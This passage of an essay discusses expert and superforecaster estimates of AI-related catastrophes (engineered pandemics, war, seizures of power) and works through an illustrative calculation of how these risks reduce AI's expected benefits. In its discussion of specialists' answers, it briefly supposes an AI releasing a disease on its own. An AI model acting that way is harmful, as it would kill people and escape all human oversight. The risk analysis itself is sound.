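| Chinese attack on Taiwan, December 2025 to June 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | Not asked | 1% |
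| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | 62% | 70% |
| Two more large democracies become authoritarian by 2040, if AI advances rapidly | As above | About 25% | Not reported |

Specialists and superforecasters disagree most about the worst outcomes. Specialists' probability estimate for an engineered disease that kills 1% of humanity is about two and a half times the superforecasters' estimate. It is nearly four times as high for one that kills 10%, and a hundred times as high for near-extinction. They disagree less about natural diseases. The specialists' estimate is about twice as high for one that kills 1% of humanity and between five and six times as high for near-extinction, but the two groups almost agree on one that kills 10%, which specialists put at 0.85% and superforecasters at 1%. Superforecasters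 were more pessimistic than specialists about the small AI-driven event, while the general public put its probability at only 35%.

It is hard to know which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so, and nobody has a track record on events in 2100. Only seven specialists answered the questions about the worst diseases, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who already study existential risk. The specialists' answers also don't fit together well. The median specialist expected no biological weapon to kill 100,000 people by 2050, but gave a 3% chance to a far larger catastrophe by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have been thinking of something the narrower questions left out, such as an AI that releases a disease on its own.

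Both groups also underestimated AI. Most participants in the 2025 study thought no model would match a top team of virologists on the written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. By their own reasoning, the annual risk should therefore be closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%, except where safeguards reduce it. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures using a model based on historical cases and expert judgement. Its estimate of the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gives many more science graduates the necessary skills. The extra risk amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

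Surveys of foreign policy experts can sound much more alarming than forecasts. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, report an Atlantic Council survey of 447 experts from late 2025. More than 40% expected a world war within ten years, and 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. These figures are the shares of experts who agreed with a statement. If every expert had put the chance of a world war at 45%, the survey would have shown that none of them expected one. For comparison, the RAND forecasters' 1% in six months would add up to about 18% over ten years if it stayed constant, though the risk could well grow as China's forces do.

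No large forecasting survey appears to have asked directly about someone using AI to seize power. The question about democracies is the nearest substitute, though a loose one. It relies on the Economist Intelligence Unit's ratings, so it would count an elected government that gradually suppresses its opposition but not a failed coup. Without assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected roughly no change from today, when two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are rated authoritarian.

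### A worked estimate

These forecasts can give a rough idea of how much the dangers take away from the promised benefits. The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose that the annual risk is 0.3% for a mass-casualty biological attack, 1% for a great-power war and 0.5% for a seizure of power in a leading AI country. The first two figures match the specialists' starting point and the lower Metaculus estimate. The third is a guess. (It has to refer to a leading AI country, because coups succeed somewhere in the world in most years.)

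The chance of getting through one year without any of the three is 0.997 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.2%. The chance of getting through ten years is about 83%, or about 58% if all three risks are three times as high.

If any of these events would destroy all the benefits, those percentages are also the expected share that people keep. But most wars and epidemics would leave some of the benefits intact. If an event destroys 40% of the benefits, people keep all of them in 83% of cases and 60% in the other 17%, for an average of about 93%. With the tripled risks, the average is about 83%.

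Governments still have to get the benefits to people. The history of vaccines and cancer treatment suggests that the share they deliver could range from about 80% for a simple injection to 20% for hospital care in poor countries.

| Share that governments deliver | No disasters | Risks as given | Risks tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% | 42% |
| 20% | 20% | 19% | 17% |

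In the table, the expected total falls far more as delivery worsens (moving down) than as the risks grow (moving across). If governments deliver half of the benefits, abolishing all three dangers would raise the expected total from 47% to 50%, while better clinics that lifted delivery to 60% would raise it to 56%. With the risks tripled, the two improvements would raise the total equally. Removing the dangers would help more than improving delivery only if an event were much more destructive. If it wiped out everything, and the risks were tripled, the expected total would be 29%. Removing the dangers would raise it to 50%, and better delivery only to 35%.

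The result depends heavily on the 40%, which is the least reliable figure in the calculation. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would probably cause a much smaller loss than that, and a nuclear war a much larger one.

The sum also treats the events as unrelated. Suppose every seizure of power happened during a war, with the same total risk of each over the decade. The chance of ten years without a disaster would rise from 83% to 88%, because the disasters would overlap. But about half of all wars would also bring a dictatorship, and a country that suffered both would lose much more than 40%. If war also caused seizures that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the total risk of a seizure would rise. Disasters also affect delivery, since a government fighting a war or an epidemic has fewer nurses to spare for cancer patients.

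A delay and a permanent loss can look the same when benefits are added up over only ten years. Suppose the benefits would arrive evenly over fifty years. A war that delayed them by five years would reduce the fifty-year total by 10%. A ruler who took power at the start and permanently withheld 40% of them would reduce it by four times as much, even if the first decade looked no worse than it would with the war.

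An average of 47% also doesn't show who would miss out. If new treatments spread as they have so far, some people would get nearly all of the promised medicine, while others, mostly those who had the least to begin with, would get almost none.

Some of these disasters could happen without AI. If the annual risks in a world without it were 0.1%, 0.7% and 0.2% (also invented), the chance of ten safe years would be about 90%, and AI would account for about 7 of the 17 percentage points of risk. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey attributed a larger share of the risk to AI for the very worst disasters. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert sees a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that AI will cause one. If progress is slow, the chance of one caused by AI falls to 2%.
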